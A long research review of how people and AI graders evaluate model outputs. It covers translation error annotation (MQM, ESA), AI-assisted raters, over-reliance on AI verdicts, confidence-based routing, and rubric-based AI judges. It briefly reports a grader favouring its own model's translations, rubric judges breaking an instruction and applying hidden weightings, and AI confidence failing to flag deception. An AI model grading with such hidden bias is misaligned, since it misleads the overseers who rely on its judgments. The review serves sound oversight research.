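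Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM will still be necessary as systems get closer in quality, partly because it showed a larger gap between two similar systems. The gap alone isn't good evidence, because MQM has a longer scale. The two professional methods agreed only moderately on individual segments (a correlation of about 0.5), so the format could matter when judging a single text. But the study can't show which method was right, because it used MQM as the standard for the others.

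In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared ESA with MQM on 13 sets of English-to-German translations. They checked each method's ranking of the translation systems against an earlier MQM campaign by other experts, which should favour MQM if it favours either method. They also replaced parts of some translations with random words to create errors that were certainly real.

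| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems ranked as in the earlier campaign | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Typical time per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Planted errors that raters highlighted | 56% | 76% |
| Damaged translations scored below the undamaged version | 86% | 78% |
| Correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation when the same raters repeated the work two months later | 0.40 | 0.19 |

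ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did, and better than the single scores from WMT. An ESA rating also cost an estimated third or so of what an MQM rating did, partly because the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage.

The planted errors come closest to testing accuracy. ESA raters highlighted fewer of them than MQM raters did, but more often gave the damaged translation a lower score. ESA raters could lower a translation's score without highlighting anything, whereas under MQM an unmarked error doesn't affect the score. ESA scores also matched the earlier campaign better than scores calculated from the same raters' highlights with an MQM-style formula. Looking for errors first and then judging the translation as a whole therefore seems to work better than adding up the marked errors.

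The agreement results are less clear. The two MQM groups used different software, which may have lowered their agreement. When the same raters repeated the work, a measure based on rank order was higher for MQM (0.21) than for ESA (0.15), although the paper's text describes ESA as better on every measure.

The marks themselves varied widely. The experts in the earlier campaign marked 3.37 errors per segment, while Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters marked 0.53 in the same translations. When the same MQM rater repeated the work after two months, the new highlights overlapped the old ones in only about 29% of cases. The rankings stayed consistent because they averaged over about 150 segments per system. Someone deciding whether to accept one document can't average in this way, so the lack of a mark is weak evidence that a passage is fine.

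WMT has since adopted ESA and used it in its 2025 evaluation (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025). The 2026 evaluation collected 561,481 marked errors, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Researchers also use such marks to assess AI systems. For example, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compares language models with professional translators on 2,854 translations. Because people's marks vary so much, a model whose marks differ from theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

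### Showing translations side by side

Raters may be inconsistent partly because they see one translation at a time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) looked at errors that appeared in two translations of the same text. With ordinary MQM, the raters' highlights for these errors matched in 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When raters saw the two translations side by side, the highlights matched in 68% and 79% of cases.

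Agreement about which translation was better also rose, from 0.22 to 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English to German. But raters who chose the better of two translations without marking anything reached 0.24 in both language pairs, slightly higher than with ordinary MQM and at about two thirds of the cost. Marking errors may not be worth the time if the only purpose is to choose between two outputs.

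*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to ESA, with English-to-Japanese translations. Showing raters three translations together instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. They may have stopped marking things that weren't really errors, or read each translation less carefully. The experiment couldn't settle this because it had no known translation errors to compare the raters' marks with.

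### When a model marks the errors first

A model can highlight suspected errors before a person starts, and the person then corrects its marks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 did this for raters using Error Span Annotation (ESA). GPT-4 was instructed to mark too much rather than miss errors, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole text for a missed error.

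| | ESA | ESA with GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors that raters highlighted | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged translations scored below the undamaged version | 86% | 76% |

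The time per error halved mainly because the texts contained more marks, most of them from GPT-4. The time per segment, which determines the cost, fell by only about 10%. The higher agreement is also hard to interpret, because two people who start from the same marks will tend to reach similar scores whether or not the marks are right.

The planted errors are more informative because the researchers made sure that GPT-4's marks didn't cover them. Raters who saw the AI's marks still highlighted more of the planted errors than raters who didn't, so they weren't limiting themselves to the passages the model had marked. Yet they were less likely to give the damaged translation a lower score. Perhaps one more error changes a rater's overall impression less when the text already has many marks.

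Raters also have to reject wrong marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding false marks to one document in each of two language pairs. They randomly chose words that none of three earlier raters had marked and labelled them as major errors. Professional translators then reviewed the documents without knowing where the marks came from. On average, the translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One translator left 79%. Over-reliance on existing marks therefore seems to vary greatly between people, and an organisation could plant a few false marks to find out who is prone to it.

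In the same study, raters who started from a model's marks took 12% less time in one language pair and 2% less in the other. The models had missed many errors, since people working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many as the models did. Riley and colleagues had no ground truth for judging quality, so they compared raters' marks with marks made by people and then reviewed by people. Starting from a model's marks improved agreement with this standard in almost every comparison. This is better evidence than agreement among raters who all saw the same AI marks, because the standard came only from people.

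Rechecking marks helped even without a model. Raters who reviewed their own earlier marks flagged 30% to 41% more errors, and their revised marks agreed better with other people's.

The choice of model to mark the errors may affect which system ranks first. When GPT-4 marked them, its own translations came first, whereas the expert campaign had put a human translation first. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan warn that their method may favour systems built on the model that marks the errors, and suggest using marks from two different models.

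### Do highlights help people fix errors?

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights on 24 professional translators correcting machine translations. A quarter of them saw plain text. The others saw highlights from one of three sources: passages other translators had changed, a model trained to detect errors, or the translation system's own uncertainty about each word. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and missing negations.

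Translators without highlights fixed 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights fixed 60% to 63%. This is fairly direct evidence that highlights make people more accurate. But only six translators worked in each format, and one result is puzzling. The group with highlights from other translators fixed one wrong acronym 58% of the time, even though it wasn't highlighted for them, and nobody without highlights fixed it. Either highlights elsewhere made that group more careful or its members were already more thorough.

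Translators also didn't always fix the errors that were highlighted. The highlights based on uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors, but translators fixed only 60% of them. Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found the highlights distracting. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster.

Highlights may help people less when they have to draw conclusions from a text than when they have to correct it. In Zaroukian's *Deductive reasoning with a simulated information extraction pipeline*, 100 people each read sets of 68 short sentences and worked out the details of a fictional terrorist attack. Software had marked some sets with labels for things such as people, vehicles and places. People were faster and more accurate without the markup, and 66% preferred the plain text.

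In a follow-up, *Evaluating Improvement in Situation Awareness and Decision-Making Through Automation*, Zaroukian, Caylor and colleagues gave markup a better chance. They highlighted by hand every phrase that could answer who, what, where or when, and removed the brackets and labels that people had found distracting. The harm disappeared, but no clear benefit replaced it:

| | Plain text (80 people) | Markup (69 people) | p |
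|---|---|---|---|
| Median correct answers, out of 7 | 6 | 6 | .93 |
| Median time | 5.7 minutes | 6.4 minutes | .19 |
| Preference (1 = plain, 21 = markup) | 11.5 | 20 | < .001 |

Both groups had a median score of 6 out of 7, which left little room for markup to improve accuracy. The researchers changed the content and appearance of the markup together, so the experiments can't show which caused the harm. People strongly preferred markup that didn't measurably help them, which is a reason not to judge an interface by whether its users like it.

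### Marked errors as training data

Marking errors in an answer may help to train a model even when the marks tell a person little. In ordinary RLHF, a model receives one reward for a whole answer and has to learn from many examples which parts deserved it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used marked errors to train separate reward models for irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information. A language model trained with these rewards wrote better long answers than one trained on people's overall preferences.

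That comparison changed both the location of the feedback and its content. In another experiment, on reducing toxic language, the same automatic scorer rated either each sentence or only the finished text, and the sentence-level rewards worked better. This is stronger evidence that location itself helps a model learn.

But training on marked errors doesn't guarantee a good error detector. Sarti and colleagues compared the trained detector in their study with the translation system's own uncertainty, which requires no marked examples. They tested how well each one identified the words that at least two of three professional translators had changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.16 for Italian and 0.19 for Dutch, and the uncertainty method scored 0.23 and 0.31. The comparison somewhat favors the uncertainty method, because the researchers chose it partly for its performance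 on these texts. Still, the result suggests that a developer should try the cheaper method before paying experts to mark errors.

### What a highlight can't show

ESA ends each segment with a "[MISSING]" tag that raters can mark, like any other word, to flag an omission. Raters seem to take omissions seriously, since the number of missing-text marks correlated with a translation's overall score almost as strongly as the number of major errors did (−0.45 and −0.52). In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, omissions made up 9% of all errors, and raters graded 61% of them as major, compared with 47% of errors overall.

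The tag records that something is missing but not what. Highlighting the untranslated words in the original would be more precise, but Kocmi and colleagues decided against it so that ESA would also work for audio and video. A rater checking an AI-written summary could highlight the chief executive's resignation in the news article. This only works when there is an original to compare with. When a research paper lacks a control group, there is no passage to highlight in the paper and no original to highlight instead, so a checklist question about control groups would probably be more useful. Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem in training, and applied their reward for completeness to the whole answer instead of any one passage.

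Other errors involve more than one passage. If a contract calls the same person "the tenant" on one page and "the lodger" on another, each word may be a fair translation, but using both is an error. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) proposes that raters who see isolated sentences miss such errors. Raters who see the whole document can catch them, but may still not look for them if they mark one segment at a time. Freitag and colleagues' raters had the full documents and classified only about 1% of the Chinese-to-English errors as inconsistencies. Such errors may be rare, or the format may make them easy to overlook. The guidelines for Contrastive ESA now include an instruction to check that terms stay consistent throughout a document.

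The opposite problem is a single mistake that affects several places. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also required a different auxiliary, so the rater marked two errors, and an MQM-style formula would count the one mistake twice.

Some faults belong to the text as a whole. ESA's tutorial includes a translation that is accurate but unnatural, and tells raters to mark nothing and give it about 70. Similarly, every line of a program can work while the program solves the wrong task. A reviewer who can only comment on particular lines might attach this serious objection to the first line, where it would look like a minor correction. An overall score would reflect the objection, but the programmer would also need a general comment explaining what to change.

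## Should raters be shown evidence, reasoning or a verdict?

A highlight shows a rater where to look, but the rater may still need outside information to judge whether the passage is true. An AI assistant can search for that information, quote what it finds, explain what the quotations mean and give a verdict. A developer can choose which of these parts the rater sees. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them the answer with a persuasive explanation. A rater who always defers adds nothing to the AI's judgment.

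### Ten groups checking the same sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what to show raters. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view served as the ground truth.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

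1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most useful quotations, copied word for word.
4. Explain what the evidence implies and give a verdict on each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

The researchers ran the AI assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs returned "accurate", its confidence was 75%. Its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well.

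The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups of about 72 online workers rated sentences from this set. One group had no help from the AI, eight saw different parts of its output, and one saw a debate. Everyone could search the web, and the instructions warned the assisted groups that the AI could be wrong.

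| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

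(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The caption of the paper's chart gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but its appendix gives 67.3%, and the split figures fit the appendix: 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4. With the higher baseline, the gain from evidence would be four points instead of six.)

Search results with quotations, which Jain and colleagues call evidence, were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall (p = .023). However, the researchers compared nine forms of help with the baseline, and this result wouldn't pass a strict correction for nine tests, which would require a p-value below about .006. Evidence alone also didn't do significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and verdicts.

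### Help that works only when it is right

The differences are much clearer when the results are split by whether the AI was right. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they over-relied on it and did far worse than people with no help (p < .001). Under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring help that would have led to the right answer, occurred in every group. Even the raters who saw reasoning and verdicts got wrong 14% of the sentences that the AI got right.

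Telling raters how confident the AI was didn't prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw a confidence score alongside the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Every score in this set was 62% or lower, so raters followed the AI even when its displayed confidence was low. Showing only the verdict caused no statistically clear over-reliance.

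Evidence helped raters when the AI's verdict was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an assistant can find a good source and then misread it. Suppose it quotes a page with the correct date of a treaty but confuses signing with ratification. A rater who sees only the quotation may get the date right, while one who also reads a fluent explanation may repeat the mistake. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that raters in the evidence group never saw the AI's verdict, which could be wrong even when the quotations were right.

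In the debate, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the debate. The debate was twice as long as the next longest format, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate in general. Every kind of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them the most.

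### Explanations in other experiments

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those given explanations relied on them too much when they were wrong. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that explanations make people follow advice more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong, and accuracy barely changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved decisions overall, but the increase in following the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

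Explanations may be less harmful when the evidence is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents that opened inside the same window. For each claim, people chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third no explanation.

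| | Explained the verdict | Explained the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations didn't significantly change reliance, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence. Warren and colleagues think access to the documents protected people from over-reliance. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group had the documents. Convenience may matter too, since only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked the links they were offered to outside sources.

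Results may differ so much between studies because some answers take less effort to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Legal paperwork seems to meet that condition. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met seven requirements, such as a correct address for the debtor. An assistant that proposed answers made them faster and more accurate, and for some requirements the person and the assistant together did better than either alone. A reviewer can quickly confirm an address the assistant has found, but a claim about history or medicine may take as long to verify as to research.

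### When is a verdict worth showing?

The DeepMind results make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI must be before its verdict does more good than harm. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

rater's accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

With evidence alone, this is 79.3p + 64.0(1 − p). With reasoning and verdicts added, it is 86p + 45(1 − p), which is higher only when p exceeds about 0.74. That version is better than no help when p exceeds about 0.53.

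| AI right on | Unaided rater | Evidence | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.4% | 71.7% | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| 60.5% (the 280 sentences) | 67.4% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| 75% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 70.3% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 90.0% |

By this estimate, showing the verdict is the best option only when the AI is right in about 74% to 76% of cases. Below that range, showing only the evidence works better. Above it, the AI alone is more accurate than a rater who sees its verdict. An organisation may still want a person involved, for example because the law requires it or because the organisation doesn't trust the AI's stated confidence.

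The case for withholding verdicts is stronger when several people rate each item, because a majority vote can't remove mistakes the raters share. When the AI is wrong, a rater who sees evidence is right 64% of the time, so a majority of five would be right about 75% of the time if they made mistakes independently. A rater who sees the verdict is right only 45% of the time, and a majority of five would be right only about 41% of the time. The break-even point between the two formats rises from 74% for a single rater to about 89% for a panel of five.

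These figures are rough. They assume that raters behave the same way however accurate the AI is, but the percentages come only from the sentences the AI found hardest. Raters would probably do better on easier sentences in every format, and they might also trust an AI more after seeing it succeed.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues chose the 280 sentences so that people would judge only the cases where they could improve on the AI. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote for the rest.

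| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence | 91.3% |
| Unaided raters, later wave | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, later wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with reasoning and verdicts, later wave | 89.3% |
| The same, plus confidence scores, later wave | 88.9% |

Routing improved accuracy in every version. The gains look small because people judged only 15% of the sentences. When they were shown evidence, their majority vote on those sentences was right 84.5% of the time, 24 percentage points higher than the AI's accuracy.

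The two-point gain from evidence (89.3% to 91.3%) is less certain. To collect enough votes, the researchers opened the evidence condition to everyone who had taken part before, so many of these raters had more practice than those in the first wave. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make accuracy look higher than it is.

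Routing also can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to raters. Even perfect raters would have missed the other 125 or so, so overall accuracy could have risen only to about 93.5%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which describes an AI grader that refers uncertain cases elsewhere, cites such confident errors as a reason not to make any automated judge the sole decision-maker when the consequences are serious.

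*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, helps explain why routing worked. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

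One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Routing by confidence tries to find the cases where people are stronger, so that combining them with the AI helps as it did with the bird photographs. The results varied enormously between experiments, though, and most of the research predates current language models.

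Routing may not work as well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain also led, tested it on reading comprehension, expert knowledge, fact-checking and spotting deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%.

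Confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the three question sets about deception, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This is a serious problem because deception is one of the things overseers most need to catch.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the 122 questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. The AI's help didn't work when it was wrong, but people did no worse than they had alone, so the researchers' term "over-reliance" is not the best description. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

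In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with long texts but not with deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced subquestions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### What practice and pay change

In the later wave of the DeepMind study, people from the same pool had become much better at fact-checking. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, and on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3%.

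Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters' accuracy. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Reasoning and verdicts without the scores did not reduce it significantly. Practised raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant had less to add. Raters also lose more accuracy by following the AI the more accurate they are relative to it.

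Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because people who were bad at the task or disliked it may have stopped taking part. That would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. Either way, an organisation that tests an assistant on new recruits can't assume it will still help the people who stay.

Bad advice can mislead even experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

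Paying for accuracy has had mixed results. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly wage if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, with or without the AI assistant. Unaided raters improved on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), however, paying people for accuracy made them seek and follow AI advice less often and improved their answers. The results may differ because those people could choose whether to consult the AI, whereas the DeepMind raters were shown its output automatically.

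### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to limit over-reliance is to keep the verdict but make people commit to an answer before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by showing 199 people photographs of meals and asking which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestions immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

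| Found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The delays reduced the damage from wrong advice by nearly half but made almost no difference overall, so people must have lost about as much by ignoring good advice as they gained by resisting bad advice. The three kinds of delay didn't differ significantly in their effects, so answering first had no special advantage.

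Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found the same trade-off among professionals. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. On findings where experts seldom disagree, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy was almost identical (90% and 91%), and the AI alone scored 94%.

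The radiologists who decided first changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them. Once people have committed to an answer, they may treat advice as a challenge and defend their answer, as people who had already guessed seemed to do in Ming's forecasting pilot.

In a trial with 70 doctors, seeing an AI's opinion before answering rather than after made little difference to the total score. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had the doctors work through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4, and other doctors graded their answers. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, and answers written without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant for the total score, but for the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's opinion first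 was better by 8.9 points (p = .026).

The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so and leaned towards what the doctor had written. A second opinion is worth less if the adviser has already seen the first, so a system that asks people to decide first should also hide their answers from the AI until it has given its own.

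Delays can also fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such methods didn't reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Recording raters' initial answers also lets researchers measure how seeing a verdict changes those answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams agreed on a guess before they saw the answers of two AI teammates, and could then keep it or change it. This let the researchers count how often the AI answers led a team to correct a wrong guess and how often they led a team to abandon a right one. An organisation could do the same with a sample of cases whose answers it knows, and use the results to decide whether its raters should see verdicts.

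## Do checklists and rubrics make AI graders more accurate?

Developers often need more judgments than people can make, so AI graders score many outputs that no person checks. So far, the results of using checklists and rubrics are about as mixed for AI graders as for human reviewers, even though a language model doesn't tire of a long list or skip items to save time.

### Three ways to grade the same answer

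A model can grade an answer in three main ways:

- It can make one holistic judgment, giving a single score or choosing the better of two answers.
- It can read the whole rubric in one pass and return either a verdict on each criterion or an overall score.
- It can judge each criterion in a separate call, after which a program adds up the verdicts.

These methods can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose a user reports crushing chest pain and a numb left arm. Answer A tells them to call an ambulance now, sit down and not drive. Answer B tells them to rest, avoid driving and see a doctor next week, then explains the possible causes and how to prevent heart disease.

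| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | Yes | No |
| Says to sit down and rest | Yes | Yes |
| Says not to drive | Yes | Yes |
| Explains possible causes | No | Yes |
| Explains how to lower future risk | No | Yes |
| Criteria met | 3 | 4 |

A sensible holistic judgment favours A, because following B could be fatal. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, with equal weights, favours B by 4 to 3. If the ambulance criterion has a weight of w and the others have a weight of 1, A scores w + 2 and B scores 4, so A wins only if w is greater than 2. If the model applies the whole rubric in one call, the result depends on what it must return. If it returns five verdicts for a program to add up, B wins again. If it returns an overall score, it can give the ambulance criterion any weight, but readers can't tell from the score what weight it used.

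Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested what graders do when a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh its criteria. They gave six models the exact score for each criterion, so the models only had to apply the rules for choosing a winner, and their responses could be checked. The models made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good on every criterion. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted and the rules didn't settle the matter, they still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In the 577 cases where the choice stayed the same after the answers were reordered, the models always picked the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had banned that rule. So if a rubric doesn't specify how to weigh its criteria, the grader may silently apply its own weighting.

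### Using a checklist only when the grader is inconsistent

Most studies give the grader a checklist for every answer or for none. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) ran each grader ten times without a checklist, and used one only if the ten verdicts varied by more than a set threshold. For example, a grader that chose the first answer seven times and the second three times had an inconsistency of 3. The researchers tried several thresholds and compared the results with always using checklists and never using them.

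They tested eight graders: GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o also wrote the checklists, in six ways:

- yes-or-no questions about the main requirements of the task;
- the same kind of checklist with half as many questions;
- the same kind with one and a half times as many;
- more specific questions that anticipate the answer, such as whether a response simplified a derivative to 4x + 5;
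- a checklist that GPT-4o had criticised and rewritten;
- a checklist written with a prompt from an earlier paper.

The target was human judgment in both of the tasks they used.

| | Choosing the better of two answers | Scoring one answer from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with human labels | 885 pairs | 250 answers |
| Agreement among the people who labelled them | Over 90% | Correlation of 0.35 on easy tasks, 0.52 on hard ones |
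| Settings in which selective use made a significant difference | 20 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Each of the eight graders used each of the six kinds of checklist, which makes 48 settings. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results, so 20 is good evidence of a real effect, although the results are not independent because all the settings shared the same pairs of answers. Six of the eight graders were least accurate on the pairs when they had no checklist. GPT-4o was an exception and did worst with the checklists it had rewritten.

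No single way of writing checklists worked best for every grader and task. When graders compared pairs of answers, specific questions worked best for GPT-4o and one other grader, the earlier paper's prompt for three, rewritten checklists for two, and a change in length for one. The ranking changed when they scored single answers. Anyone using this approach will therefore need some human-labelled cases to find out which checklist suits their grader. They will also have to grade answers repeatedly to learn whether a checklist is necessary.

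Checklists may have failed to improve the 1-to-5 scores because the human experts disagreed so much. If people can't agree on a score, comparing a grader's scores with theirs is unlikely to reveal an improvement. This explanation is uncertain because the two tasks also used different questions and different kinds of judgment.

Furuhashi and colleagues examined checklists that moved the scores of one of the smallest graders away from people's scores. About 40% of the items in these checklists contributed to the shift, though usually only slightly. Yet the researchers judged more than 85% of a sample of those contributing items usable, and most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written. Either the grader was misapplying good criteria or the human scorers hadn't followed them. If the scorers hadn't followed them, agreement with people would understate how much the checklists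 helped.

### One call or many?

Grading each criterion in a separate call should stop a model's verdict on one criterion from influencing its verdict on the next. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared this method with showing the model all the criteria at once and asking for a verdict on each. They tested three recent, inexpensive models on nine human-labelled datasets, which included chemistry answers, medical advice and essays.

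Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed practically equal accuracy, seven were inconclusive and four showed a clear difference. On essays by language learners, whole-rubric grading was about six points more accurate than separate calls for two of the models. Separate calls were more accurate by 5.3 points for one model on long answers to everyday questions, and by 4.5 points for another on replies from AI assistants. Only the essay results stayed significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy on the essays was still low with whole-rubric grading, which raised the best of the three models from 30% to 36%. Individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time.

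Much of the difference between the two methods came from the model's own inconsistency. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 24% of its verdicts when the researchers switched methods, but it also changed 14% when they repeated the same whole-rubric requests on a sample of cases. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, so this evidence gives little reason to pay for them without first testing them on the task.

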